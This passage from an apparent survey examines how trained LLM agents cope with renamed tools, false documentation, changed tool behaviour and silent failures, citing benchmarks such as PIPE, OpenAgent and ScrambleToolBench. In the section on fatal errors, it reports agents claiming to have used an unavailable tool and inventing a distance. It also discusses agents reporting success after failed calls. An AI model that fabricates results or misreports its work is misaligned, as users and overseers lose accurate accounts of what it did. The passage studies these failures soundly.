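A stable score may also mean that the evaluator changed nothing important. In SQLGym, only the label that introduces a query changes. The query language stays the same, including all the command names, which the model knew long before this training. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the agent would cope with unfamiliar commands.

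### Repeating the old names after an error

The trained agents sometimes kept using the old action names after being corrected. In one run in the shop environment with renamed actions, the prompt listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions. The agent wrote a "click" call, received a message to use "press" instead, and wrote another "click" call. In the household environment, an agent kept writing "go to" after receiving a message to write "navigate to".

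Gu and colleagues counted how often models called tools by their old names. In SciWorld, with synonyms replacing those names, the small Gemma model averaged 0.15 such calls per task before training and 13.2 after it. Qwen3-8B went from 0.01 to 3.7. Untrained models rarely did this in most environments, but in SQLGym the small Gemma model used the old label 6.9 times per task before training and 0.4 times after it. That label is a common convention in programming text, so the habit probably came from the model's general training.

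If an agent keeps using an old tool name just after reading the correction, that is good evidence of a fixed habit but poor evidence about whether it knows what the action does. An agent that writes "click" on the right product may understand the shop well and be unable to stop using the wrong word.

A more lenient version of the test would show whether the score drops because calls using the old names are rejected. In this version, the prompt lists only the new names, but the translation layer accepts the old ones too. If the score returns to its original level, the agent was still choosing the right actions, and the whole drop came from rejected calls. PIPE's main results don't include this version.

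### Measuring the preference for old names

Gu and colleagues also offer the agent both names at once. Each action has an old name and a synonym, both work, and the prompt states that they are equivalent. *Interface Reliance*, or IR, measures how strongly the agent prefers the old ones:

$$IR = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right)$$

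Here K is the number of tasks, the two n's are the agent's call counts under each name in task k, and α is a small constant, normally 1, that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no overall preference. The evaluator runs every task twice, once with the old names first in the prompt and once with the new names first, and combines the counts.

Suppose a calendar agent can use either `move_event` or `reschedule_entry`, and its combined counts over three tasks are as follows:

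| Task | Calls to `move_event` | Calls to `reschedule_entry` | Ratio with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 6/1 = 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4/2 = 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The formula gives the geometric mean of the ratios. Here that is the cube root of 6 × 2 × 0.5, or about 1.8. The ordinary average would be 2.8, mostly because of the first task. Agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so a few long tasks would often dominate an ordinary average.

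In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, a trained AgentLM model had an IR of 15.50, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. (Gu and colleagues list the model as 13b here and as 14b in their main results.) In this version, PIPE renames only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that introduce each part of the agent's message, so the 15.50 measures attachment to a message format rather than to the names of household actions. The AgentGym version does rename the thirteen household actions, and IR there ranged from 1.13 to 4.37 for trained models and stayed close to 1 for untrained ones.

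IR also depends on the length of the tasks and on α. If an agent calls a tool n times per task and always uses the old name, its IR with α = 1 is n + 1, so it can't exceed 2 when each task needs one call. AgentLM's IR rises to 29.81 with α = 0.5 and falls to 8.34 with α = 2. These two values and the one for α = 1 are consistent with an agent that uses the old name about 14 or 15 times per task and almost never uses the new one.

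An IR near 1 does not rule out a problem. The same AgentLM model had an IR of exactly 1.00 in WebShop, where its score had collapsed after renaming. An agent gets 1 if it uses both names equally, if it always uses whichever name comes first in the prompt, or if it makes no valid calls at all. Evaluators should publish the raw counts alongside IR so that readers can distinguish these cases.

### Following the drop through training

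A model's dependence on tool names can change during training in ways its ordinary score doesn't show. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the AgentBench trajectories and tested it after each one. In the database environment, the early passes raised its score with the original names but lowered it with the new ones, and IR increased. With further training, the score with the new names recovered, the gap narrowed, and IR fell slightly. A developer who stopped early because the original score looked good could have kept one of the versions most sensitive to renaming.

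More training doesn't always help. The recovery was weaker in the operating-system environment, where the agent types shell commands. Gu and colleagues take this to mean that the habit is harder to overcome when names carry no meaning, but the recovery they report came mainly with the meaningless symbols, which if anything suggests the opposite. In SciWorld, the gap persisted through all eight passes for both Qwen3-8B and the small Gemma model.

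### When the description is false

PIPE leaves the tool descriptions intact, whereas Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered them in some of the tests in *AgentPerturb*. They took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks of office and software work and changed one source of information at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool documentation. Each change removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, and a separate model checked that the task was still solvable. All ten models tested did worse on both benchmarks, with scores falling by an average of 22 per cent on one and 26 per cent on the other.

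Xu and colleagues compared how different edits to the tool documentation affected one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool from the list lowered it by 5.3. Each figure comes from 19 cases, so the drops are consistent with net losses of four tasks and one task, respectively. The two groups also contain different tasks, and Xu and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive only.

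Their explanation for the difference is plausible. An agent can notice that a tool is missing and look for another way, but a false description produces no error to signal that anything is wrong. In one case, the new description of `read_text_file` falsely stated that the tool could read only certain types of file. Agents also seem slow to suspect their inputs. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after an edit of some kind although it had succeeded on the same task without the edit. In 27 of these runs, its reasoning never mentioned that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and it did not suggest in any of the 30 that someone had altered the instructions or tools.

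The replacement descriptions are false, so they change more than the surface wording. A drop in score therefore indicates that the agent believed the documentation, which is usually sensible, rather than that it relied on wording alone. The result shows a weakness that PIPE can't detect. An agent that reads carefully will keep its score when the names change, yet it may know nothing about the tool beyond what the description claims.

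### Finding the stage at which a call fails

A lower score doesn't show where the agent went wrong. Suppose an agent using a calendar with renamed tools picks the tool that cancels events instead of the one that moves them, then fills in the arguments for a cancellation. A simple check of the arguments would mark them as wrong, although the agent's mistake was choosing the wrong tool.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) trace such errors to their source. They divide a tool call into choosing the tool, understanding its documentation, filling in the arguments, and interpreting the result, with overall success as a final check. A program records the visible error and works backwards to the earliest stage that could have caused it. In the calendar case, it would attribute the error to the choice of tool. The test uses simulated tools with fixed outputs, and each task needs only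 one call.

Zheng and colleagues tested seven general models, which succeeded on 97.9 per cent of unaltered tasks. Success fell to 93.0 per cent when the tools had new names, and to 92.7 per cent when the descriptions were more abstract and no longer shared phrases with the request. Other kinds of change reduced success far more. When the researchers altered the data that the tools returned, average success was 45.5 per cent. Models without special training on a particular interface can evidently cope with most renaming, as they could in PIPE. But the benchmark doesn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show what training on these tools would change.

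The interface changes also included making similar tools harder to tell apart. Of the failures these changes caused, 89.1 per cent began with the agent choosing the wrong tool. Zheng and colleagues tested this diagnosis on 30 such tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. When they put explicit aliases next to the altered names, the model's successes rose from 21 to 30, so it could do the rest of each task once it knew which tool was which. An evaluator who sees a drop after renaming should run the same check, because it needs only one extra line per tool and no further training.

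### Does the agent still know what the tool does?

A drop in success after renaming shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the old names, but the agent may still know what the tools do. After thousands of episodes, an agent might write `move_event` out of habit and make mistakes when the name changes, while still knowing that the call releases the room.

To find out, the evaluator writes the call for the agent and asks it to predict the result, first under the old name and then under the new one. Because the evaluator writes the call, the agent's habit of writing old names can't affect the test. As in the tests of explanation, the questions should concern effects that only the training observations revealed, such as the room. The base model should answer the same questions.

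An agent that predicts the room's release only when the tool has its old name may have tied what it learned to that name. It may also be reasonably allowing for the possibility that a tool with a new name is a different tool with different side effects. Adding the sentence "`z1` is the tool formerly called `move_event`" helps test whether the agent lacks the knowledge altogether. If it then predicts the release correctly, it knew what the tool does but hadn't applied that knowledge to the new name.

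Stable success is just as ambiguous. Tajdini and colleagues train agents to be stable by replacing tool names with neutral identifiers such as `function_01`, showing the agent two versions of each interface, and penalising it when its preferences among equivalent tools differ between them. This recovered 10.5 per cent of accuracy under new interface changes without reducing accuracy under the original interface. That is useful for deployment, but an agent trained this way could pick the right tool from its description without ever having called it, so its stability would not show whether it knows about the room. Its answers to the same prediction questions would show that.

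| Task success after renaming | Trained agent's predictions of undocumented effects | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Better than the base model's under both names | It knows the effects, but writes old names out of habit |
| Falls | Better under the old name only | It has tied its knowledge to the name, or doubts that the tool is the same |
| Falls | No better under either name | It relies on names, with no sign that it learned the effects |
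| Holds | Better than the base model's under both names | It learned the effects and can apply them to the renamed tool |
| Holds | No better under either name | It reads the documentation well |

The third and last rows need the same safeguards against under-elicitation as any other prediction test.

If an agent still succeeds after the names and descriptions change, a false description can test it further. The evaluator adds the claim "the event keeps its room" to the description of `move_event` without changing the tool, then asks whether the event's room, Room 4, will be free after the call. An agent that relies only on the description will say no. Experience with running the tool gives an agent a reason to say yes, but it may still defer to the documentation because tools do change. The prompt should therefore state that the tool works as before and that its description may contain mistakes.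 If the trained agent then predicts that the room will be free much more often than its base model does, the description can't be the source of that prediction.

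## Changing what a tool does and watching the agent adapt

Unlike a false description, a behaviour perturbation changes what the tool does, but not its name or arguments. Suppose the calendar's developers rewrite `move_event` so that the meeting room moves with the event. Before the rewrite, an agent that had to move the budget review from 2 pm to 3 pm and keep a room for it would call `move_event` and then `book_room`. If it makes the same two calls afterwards, the review ends up with two rooms.

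What this kind of test measures depends on how the agent can find out about the change.

| Design | In the calendar | What it measures | What an agent running on memorised calls does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The new description states that the room moves too | Reading | Books a second room anyway |
| Revealed | The description doesn't mention the room, but the response lists Room 4 at 3 pm | Learning from a surprise | Keeps booking a second room, however many responses it has seen |
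| Silent | The tool returns "Event updated" but leaves the review at 2 pm | Checking the state | Reports success |

### Two agents in a changed world

The most detailed comparison of training methods under such changes is *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, which Lv, Wu and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 questions about places in Beijing, such as the phone number at an address or the price of a ticket, and tested them on 880 more. In this setting, called OpenAgent, the agents had 12 tools, most of which take one fact about a place and return another. They replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings and used different places for training and testing, so the agents couldn't answer from memory.

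One copy learned by fine-tuning on successful demonstrations, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the correct format. The table gives the percentage of the 880 tasks answered correctly at the end of training. For tests that change a single tool, the row gives the result of changing the one that looks up adult ticket prices.

| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
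|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Familiar tool forbidden, new one provided | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Price multiplier changed from 0.5 to 0.1 | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Tool dependencies reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Tool returns nothing, with no warning | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Error message gives a new required value | 28.9 | 56.0 | 91.4 |

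Many of the 880 tasks never use the changed tool, so the figures understate how often an agent failed when the change mattered.

### When the documentation announces the change

In the forbidden-tool test, the old price tool keeps its name, but its description now restricts it to calculating service fees. A new tool with an unfamiliar name returns the ticket price. The fine-tuned agent lost half its accuracy. The new name can't explain much of this drop, because the agent still scored 78.5 per cent when the new name replaced the old one, and did badly only when the familiar tool was still on the list. It called the forbidden tool at a rate of 23.4, compared with 4.8 for the agent trained with reinforcement learning and 1.6 for the untrained model (apparently percentages of calls).

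The multiplier test changes a tool's rule but keeps its name. The price tool returns a discounted price, and a typical question asks for the original price. The discounted price was 0.5 times the original in training, but the description in the test gives 0.1. The score of the agent trained with reinforcement learning didn't fall. The fine-tuned agent's score fell by 13 points, a large drop given that only about a third of the data is questions about prices.

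Each agent lost about 52 per cent of its accuracy when the test reversed the dependencies between tools. In training, one tool went from a place's name to its coordinates, another from the coordinates to the phone number, and a third from the phone number back to the name. The test ran this circle backwards, so the name led directly to the phone number. Lv and colleagues report that both agents often behaved as if the old order still held, even though the documentation described the new one.

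The reversed tools also have new names, but another test suggests that names matter little to the reinforcement-learned agent. That agent scored 87.8 per cent in a medical setting where all twelve tools were renamed but kept their old dependencies. The reversed order must therefore account for most of its fall to 43.6 per cent. The reversed tasks may also be harder in themselves, since the untrained model lost 31 per cent of its own, much lower, score. Both trained agents still beat the untrained model, but they kept only 37 or 38 per cent of their original gain over it.

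Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents to read what tools do, which lets them adapt to local changes, while fine-tuning ties behaviour to familiar names. The difference between the two agents is large and consistent, but this explanation is less certain. On the forbidden-tool test, the reinforcement-learned agent lost 29.6 per cent of its accuracy, almost the same as the untrained model's 29.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning may have done less damage than fine-tuning to an ability the model already had, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' research on forgetting. The reinforcement-learned agent had also met basic error codes during training, whereas the demonstrations contained only successful runs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the experience it provided.

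### When the feedback spells out the change

Two of the tests put the new rule in an error message. One message names a replacement tool, and the other gives a new value for a verification code that the call must include. The agent has to read the message but doesn't have to work anything out, so these tests are closer to the announced design than to tests of learning from a surprise.

The reinforcement-learned agent nearly always followed these messages. Lv and colleagues score this as e^−(n−1), where n is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool or value, so an agent scores 1 if it switches after one failure and 0.37 if it switches after two. With replacement tools, the reinforcement-learned agent averaged at least 0.99 for each of the three tools tested, and the fine-tuned agent averaged between 0.12 and 0.32. With new values, the fine-tuned agent averaged 0.04 or less. Two of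 its averages were 0.0000. Under the formula, an average that low would require at least eleven failures in every task, so the researchers probably gave zero to runs in which the agent never switched.

In one such run, the distance tool returned a message saying it now required mode 3. The fine-tuned agent invented the explanation that one of the two places had become a "sub-point" of the other, and called an unrelated phone-number tool.

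An agent that switches promptly can still get the wrong answer. When the distance tool was changed to require a new value, the agent trained with reinforcement learning got a perfect adaptation score but lost a quarter of its accuracy.

OpenAgent comes closest to testing what an agent infers by itself in the case where the tool returned nothing. A working alternative was available, but no message pointed to it. The advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning almost disappeared in this case. Across the three tools, the fine-tuned agent lost 24 to 44 per cent of its accuracy and the reinforcement-learned agent lost 24 to 45 per cent.

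### Noticing a fatal error and answering anyway

The last of these tests makes a necessary tool fail and provides no alternative, so the agent should say that the question can't be answered. The fine-tuned agent did this in 0.2 per cent of cases, compared with 12.2 per cent for the untrained model. Lv and colleagues also describe the rate as low for the agent trained with reinforcement learning, but they show it only in a graph.

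The two agents failed differently. After reading that the distance tool was unavailable, the fine-tuned agent claimed to have used it and gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The reinforcement-learned agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer. In other runs, the reinforcement-learned agent refused.

Lv and colleagues attribute the invented answers to a reward designed on the assumption that every problem has a solution. The reward formula supports this explanation, because a refusal or a wrong guess could earn at most the 0.2 for format, while a correct guess could also earn the other 0.8. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether the agent noticed the error and what it did next. An agent that correctly describes a failure and then makes up a number has understood the observation but responded to it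 badly.

### Perturbations in the training data

As a remedy, Lv and colleagues alter 30 per cent of the fine-tuning data, a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. Some of the altered examples contain an unexpected message followed by the correct response to it. Some end in a fatal error and a refusal, and some have rewritten tool names and documentation.

The next table gives the results before and after adding these examples. The first three result columns show the change in accuracy relative to unchanged tools, in per cent, and the last shows how often the agent refused after a fatal error.

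| Training steps | Forbidden tool | Replacement tool in error message | Reversed dependencies | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −67.7 → +28.6 | −48.2 → +26.5 | −39.9 → +22.7 | 0.3 → 99.3 |
| 400 | −53.9 → +5.6 | −45.4 → +4.9 | −32.5 → −2.8 | 0.0 → 97.8 |
| 600 | −51.3 → −2.5 | −46.4 → −2.9 | −33.0 → −10.7 | 0.1 → 99.6 |
| 800 | −50.4 → −4.1 | −45.3 → −5.3 | −28.0 → −9.8 | 0.2 → 99.6 |

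The plus signs most likely show higher accuracy than the plainly fine-tuned agent had on unchanged tools, which was still only 66 per cent after 200 steps. They can't mean that changing the tools made the tasks easier. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For reversed dependencies, its detailed results give the fine-tuned agent a fall of 51.8 per cent after 800 steps, not 28.0, and the figures for replacement tools don't match either. Only the forbidden-tool column agrees, so the other columns are safer for comparing fine-tuned agents with each other than with the agent trained by reinforcement learning.

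The improvements are very large. To see whether they reflect understanding or practice at the test, it helps to look at agents that received only one kind of altered example:

| Altered examples (800 steps) | Forbidden tool | Replacement tool in error message | Reversed dependencies | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Unexpected messages | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
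| Fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Rewritten names and documentation | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Each kind of example helps most on the test that resembles it. An agent that has learned to respond to unexpected messages hardly ever refuses after a fatal error, and one that has learned to refuse is little better at following a redirection. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the specific variations in the test set, but the categories are largely the same, so practice at the test explains much of the gain.

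Rewritten names and documentation also helped agents with reversed dependencies, which no training example contained. This is the best evidence of something broader, but these agents had probably learned to read descriptions more carefully, which again requires no knowledge beyond what the descriptions contain. The refusal figures also need a control, because an agent that gave up after every error would score 100 per cent. A fair test would include errors that go away on a second attempt and a kind of change unlike any in the training data.

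### When only the results reveal the change

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how agents learn from surprise. Its 28 tools have random names and no descriptions, and the agent must work out what each one does while solving five tasks in a row. In one condition, seven of the names swap functions between tasks without the agent being told, so calling a name that used to read a file might now list network connections.

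The agent can recover efficiently by using the output of each wrong call to choose the next one. Suppose it calls the name that used to read files and gets a list of network connections. If it remembers which name used to list connections, it can call that one next, and repeat this until a file appears. The seven swapped functions form a single cycle, so this takes at most six extra calls, while searching the other names at random would take about 14 on average.

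The agents generally didn't find this method. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes both with and without the swaps, but the swaps raised its average number of actions from 116 to 194. Toh and colleagues see this as a failure to reason from what the agents had learned. But Sonnet 5 had successfully used only about 22 of the 28 functions by the end of the first task. The method is guaranteed to work only for an agent that has identified all 28, so some searching was unavoidable.

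These models had no training on the tools beyond the episode. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists a closely related case as untested: a tool changes permanently while the agent's memory and learned habits still fit the old version.

### Coding each answer by the rule it follows

Scoring answers only as right or wrong discards much of the information in these tests. An agent that answers wrongly after the tool changes may have applied the old rule or made an unrelated mistake, and only the first is evidence that it learned the old rule. The evaluator should calculate in advance the answer each rule would give, then label every answer "old rule", "new rule" or "other".

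An example from Lv and colleagues shows why it is worth coding answers by calculation. The price tool returned a discounted price of 18.8. The full price is 188 under the new multiplier of 0.1 and 37.6 under the old one of 0.5. The fine-tuned agent wrote that the multiplier was 0.1 but gave the answer as 94.0, followed by 188 in brackets. Lv and colleagues describe this as a return to 0.5, but 94.0 is 18.8 divided by 0.2, the multiplier that the child-price tool had in training. The correct code is "other", or a separate code for another tool's old rule.

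Classifying an agent's behaviour by calculation is also more reliable than asking a model to classify it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two model judges sorted runs into behavioural categories with an agreement of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the same runs was 0.91 when the measure compared the agent's answer with the true one.

Suppose the calendar's `move_event` tool now moves a meeting's room booking along with the meeting, but its description doesn't mention this. In one long session, the agent handles six requests to move a meeting and keep a room for it. Before each `move_event` call runs, the evaluator asks which room, if any, the meeting will have at its new time. The evaluator asks this in a copy of the conversation so that the question can't alert the original agent. An answer of "none" matches the old rule, the meeting's current room matches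 the new one, and any other answer is recorded as "other". After each call, the tool's response shows the agent which room the meeting has.

| Call | Trained agent | Base model | Agent on memorised calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old rule | Other | Other |
| 2 | Old rule | New rule | Other |
| 3 | New rule | New rule | Other |
| 4–6 | New rule | New rule | Other |
| Surprising results before adaptation | 2 | 1 | More than 5 |

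The agent is considered to have adapted at the first of two consecutive answers that follow the new rule, so that a single lucky guess doesn't count. The evaluator also records whether the agent then books a second room. An agent that answers correctly under the new rule but still makes the unnecessary booking has updated its knowledge without changing its habit.

### Why the better-informed agent may adapt more slowly

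The base model does better than the trained agent on the count alone. But an agent that has learned how the old tool worked has good reason to doubt a single odd result, which might be a glitch or someone else's booking.

Suppose the trained agent gives a 1 per cent chance to the tool having changed, and then sees a surprising result that would always occur if the tool had changed but only 5 per cent of the time if it hadn't. That result multiplies the odds of a change by 20, from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 17 per cent. A second such result raises it to 80 per cent. If the base model began by thinking the old and new rules equally likely, one result would bring it to 95 per cent. Both models reason correctly, but the trained agent adapts more slowly because it began with more knowledge of the tool.

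Toh and colleagues' results illustrate the problem. They treat "stale" calls, in which an agent uses a name for the function it had before the swap, as a sign of inertia. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged only 0.02 stale calls per task, but it didn't solve a single task in this condition, so it had few old beliefs to hold on to. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.33 and solved every task. The first stale call after a swap is also the most sensible call to make, since the agent can't know that the name's function has changed until it tries it.

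Asking for a prediction before and after the first surprising result separates these cases.

| Before the surprise | After it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | New rule | The agent had learned the old behaviour and updates quickly |
| Old rule | Old rule | It had learned the old behaviour, and treats the result as an exception or ignores it |
| Other | New rule | It shows no sign of having learned the old behaviour, but learns from what it sees |
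| Other | Other | It neither knew the old behaviour nor learned the new one, or can't answer the question |

Repeating the surprising result distinguishes the two explanations in the second row, because an agent that was treating it as an exception should change its mind when it keeps happening. Interpreting the fourth row requires control questions.

A single answer may be a guess, so the evaluator should run many sessions. If the trained agent's first answer follows the old rule in 85 of 100 sessions and the base model's first answer does so in only 30, training probably taught the agent what `move_event` used to do with the room, even if the agent adapts slowly afterwards. As in the tests of explanation, this conclusion holds only if the description used in training didn't mention the room.

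### When the tool reports success wrongly

An agent has no reason to suspect a silent change unless it checks the tool's output. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives examples from ordinary software in which the tool still returns a success status, such as a search that ignores one of its filters or a total that stops at a cap.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice faulty tool results. He ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, introducing either one fault or none in each run. When the tool returned an error message, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of cases. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with one item missing, they did so in 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of cases where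 the call had worked, so wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Telling two Claude models to check each result made no measurable difference.

The wrong values had almost no effect on the final state of the environment. Agents reached the same state as in a fault-free run in 60.4 per cent of cases, while two fault-free runs ended in the same state in 63.3 per cent. The fault altered only what the tool returned, so an agent could do everything correctly and still give the user a false figure. A benchmark that checked only the final state would not detect that error.

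In the calendar's silent design, the tool returns its normal response but leaves the calendar in the wrong state. Until the agent looks up the review, it has the same information as if the call had worked, so how often it looks measures its caution rather than its knowledge of the change. Training may reasonably reduce that caution, because an agent that has read "Event updated" thousands of times and never found it false has learned that checking usually wastes a call. The agent's behavior after looking is more informative. If it finds the review still at 2 pm and reports success, it has failed to compare the result with what the call should have done.

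### Errors on the first call

An error message can be false too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tools that carry out an action but then report an error or a timeout. If `move_event` emails 40 attendees and then times out, retrying immediately may email them all again. An agent that expects the tool to send emails should look up the event before retrying.

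Most tests of tool failure reward a simple retry. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) altered 199 single-step tasks in 22 ways and tested 21 models. Its "transition perturbations" replace the result of the agent's first call with one of six errors, such as a timeout, a refused login or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The tool's rules stay the same and a correct second call earns full credit, so an agent can pass by repeating a correct first call. This apparently holds even for the invalid-parameter message, so an agent that believed the message and left the parameter out would fail.

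Zhou and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 3,984 randomly perturbed examples. These contained misspelt requests, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no errors from running a tool. Their results allow a comparison of four versions of the model:

| Version | Unaltered tasks (%) | After an error on the first call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.8 | 37.1 |
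| Fine-tuned | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean data | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, perturbed data | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Training on perturbed data instead of clean data reduced the number of points the model lost to errors by about 27 per cent, although its training included no such errors. But it still lost 23.1 points, almost as many as the 23.7 lost by the untrained model. The perturbations mostly undid the fragility that training on clean data had added.

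Over 1,194 attempts, the model gave up without a second call about 240 times, down from 380, while its wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying, which fits these counts well and doesn't require the model to know anything new about what the tools do. A version of the benchmark in which some calls that appeared to fail had taken effect would penalise blind retrying and give credit to agents that check before retrying.

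## Reading tool effects from the model's internal activations

All the tests so far rely on what an agent writes, either an answer or a tool call. An agent may have information that shows up in neither, for instance because training has weakened its habit of answering questions. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts one chosen fact from the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

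### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Llama-3.3-70B, each vector has 8,192 numbers.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's activations show that a `move_event` call will release a room. The evaluator takes transitions from the shared pool, runs the model over each history and call, and saves the vector z at one token and one layer. Each transition also gets a label y, which is 1 if the call released a room and 0 if it didn't. A linear probe, usually a logistic regression, estimates the probability that y is 1:

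$$p=\sigma(w\cdot z+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

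over N labelled transitions. The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong, and the second, whose strength λ the evaluator sets, keeps the weights small. The model itself doesn't change.

The evaluator then scores the probe on transitions it hasn't seen. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A score on the training examples would be meaningless, because a linear probe with far more inputs than training examples can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) joined the vectors from all of Llama-3.3-70B's layers, which gave 663,552 numbers per example, and used 900 training examples.

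The best token for probing a tool's effect is usually the last one of the call. Earlier tokens may come before the event's identifier, in which case their activations can't reflect which event will move. Later tokens belong to the observation, and if that lists the freed room, a successful probe shows only that the model can read the observation. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) also used the last token of the call, in a study of tool-call errors. It collected activations by running stored calls back through each model, a procedure that also lets an evaluator probe several models on identical transitions.

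The best layer to probe is hard to guess in advance. Yeats and colleagues saved every fifth layer and found that probes worked best in the middle to late ones. Combining all the layers can help. For Qwen3-14B, Sun and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.957 from all layers together, 0.920 from the middle layer and 0.929 from the last. An evaluator who tries twenty layers and reports the best one will overstate the result, so they should choose the layer on one set of held-out transitions and compute the score on another.

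### Labels that describe the state after a call

The label must be a fact about the environment after the call, such as whether the room is free, and the evaluator takes it from the copies of the state rather than from the tool's response. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) used labels of this kind in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to write complete plans in two simple worlds. In Blocksworld, an arm stacks blocks, and in Logistics, aeroplanes carry packages between cities. Most training examples gave a goal, a starting state and a list of actions, without the states in between. The models trained this way reached the goal on 99.2 per cent of new problems.

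Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, whether valid or not, and averaged the activations over that action's tokens. One set of probes predicted whether the action was valid, and another predicted whether statements about the world, such as "block 1 is on block 2", would be true after it. They scored the probes by F1, which suits data where often over 90 per cent of the candidate actions are invalid, because a probe that always predicts "invalid" scores zero.

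The validity probes reached an F1 of about 1.0 by the middle layers, whatever the training data. The probes for the statements predicted perfectly whether the arm would be empty, but did badly on which block was on top of which. In Logistics, scores were lowest for the location of packages. The paper concludes that the models recovered only part of the world's rules.

Even the perfect score is weak evidence that the model tracks the state, because the action's name is enough to determine the answer. In Blocksworld, a valid `pick-up` or `unstack` always leaves the arm holding a block, and a valid `put-down` or `stack` always leaves it empty. The probe read activations from the tokens that contain that name. Statements about which block sits on which are a better test because they depend on the earlier steps of the plan.

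### Does better state information help later training?

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025; not the team that built WoW-bench) instead trained models on states and then measured how much they gained from reinforcement learning. They trained small transformers from scratch to solve Rubik's cubes. The input was the colours of a scrambled cube followed by moves, so it never included the cube's state after a move. Some models first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves. All the models then learned to imitate optimal solutions, and finally went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for solving the cube.

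The probes predicted the colour of each square after each move. On the smaller cube, with two squares along each edge, probe accuracy was 0.39 for a model without state training. Five passes over an eighth of the state-training data raised it to 0.75. On the standard cube, accuracy without state training was higher, at 0.56, perhaps because one turn moves only 20 of the 54 squares, so a probe can do fairly well by reading the original colours.

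To link probe accuracy to later gains, the researchers trained 41 models per cube, varying only the amount of state training. They then measured how many percentage points reinforcement learning added to the models' task success.

| | Small cube | Standard cube |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of probe accuracy with later gain, all 41 models | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Same, without the group with the lowest probe accuracy (34 models) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
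| Average gain, lowest remaining group → highest group | 9.4 → 23.9 points | 4.7 → 6.0 points |

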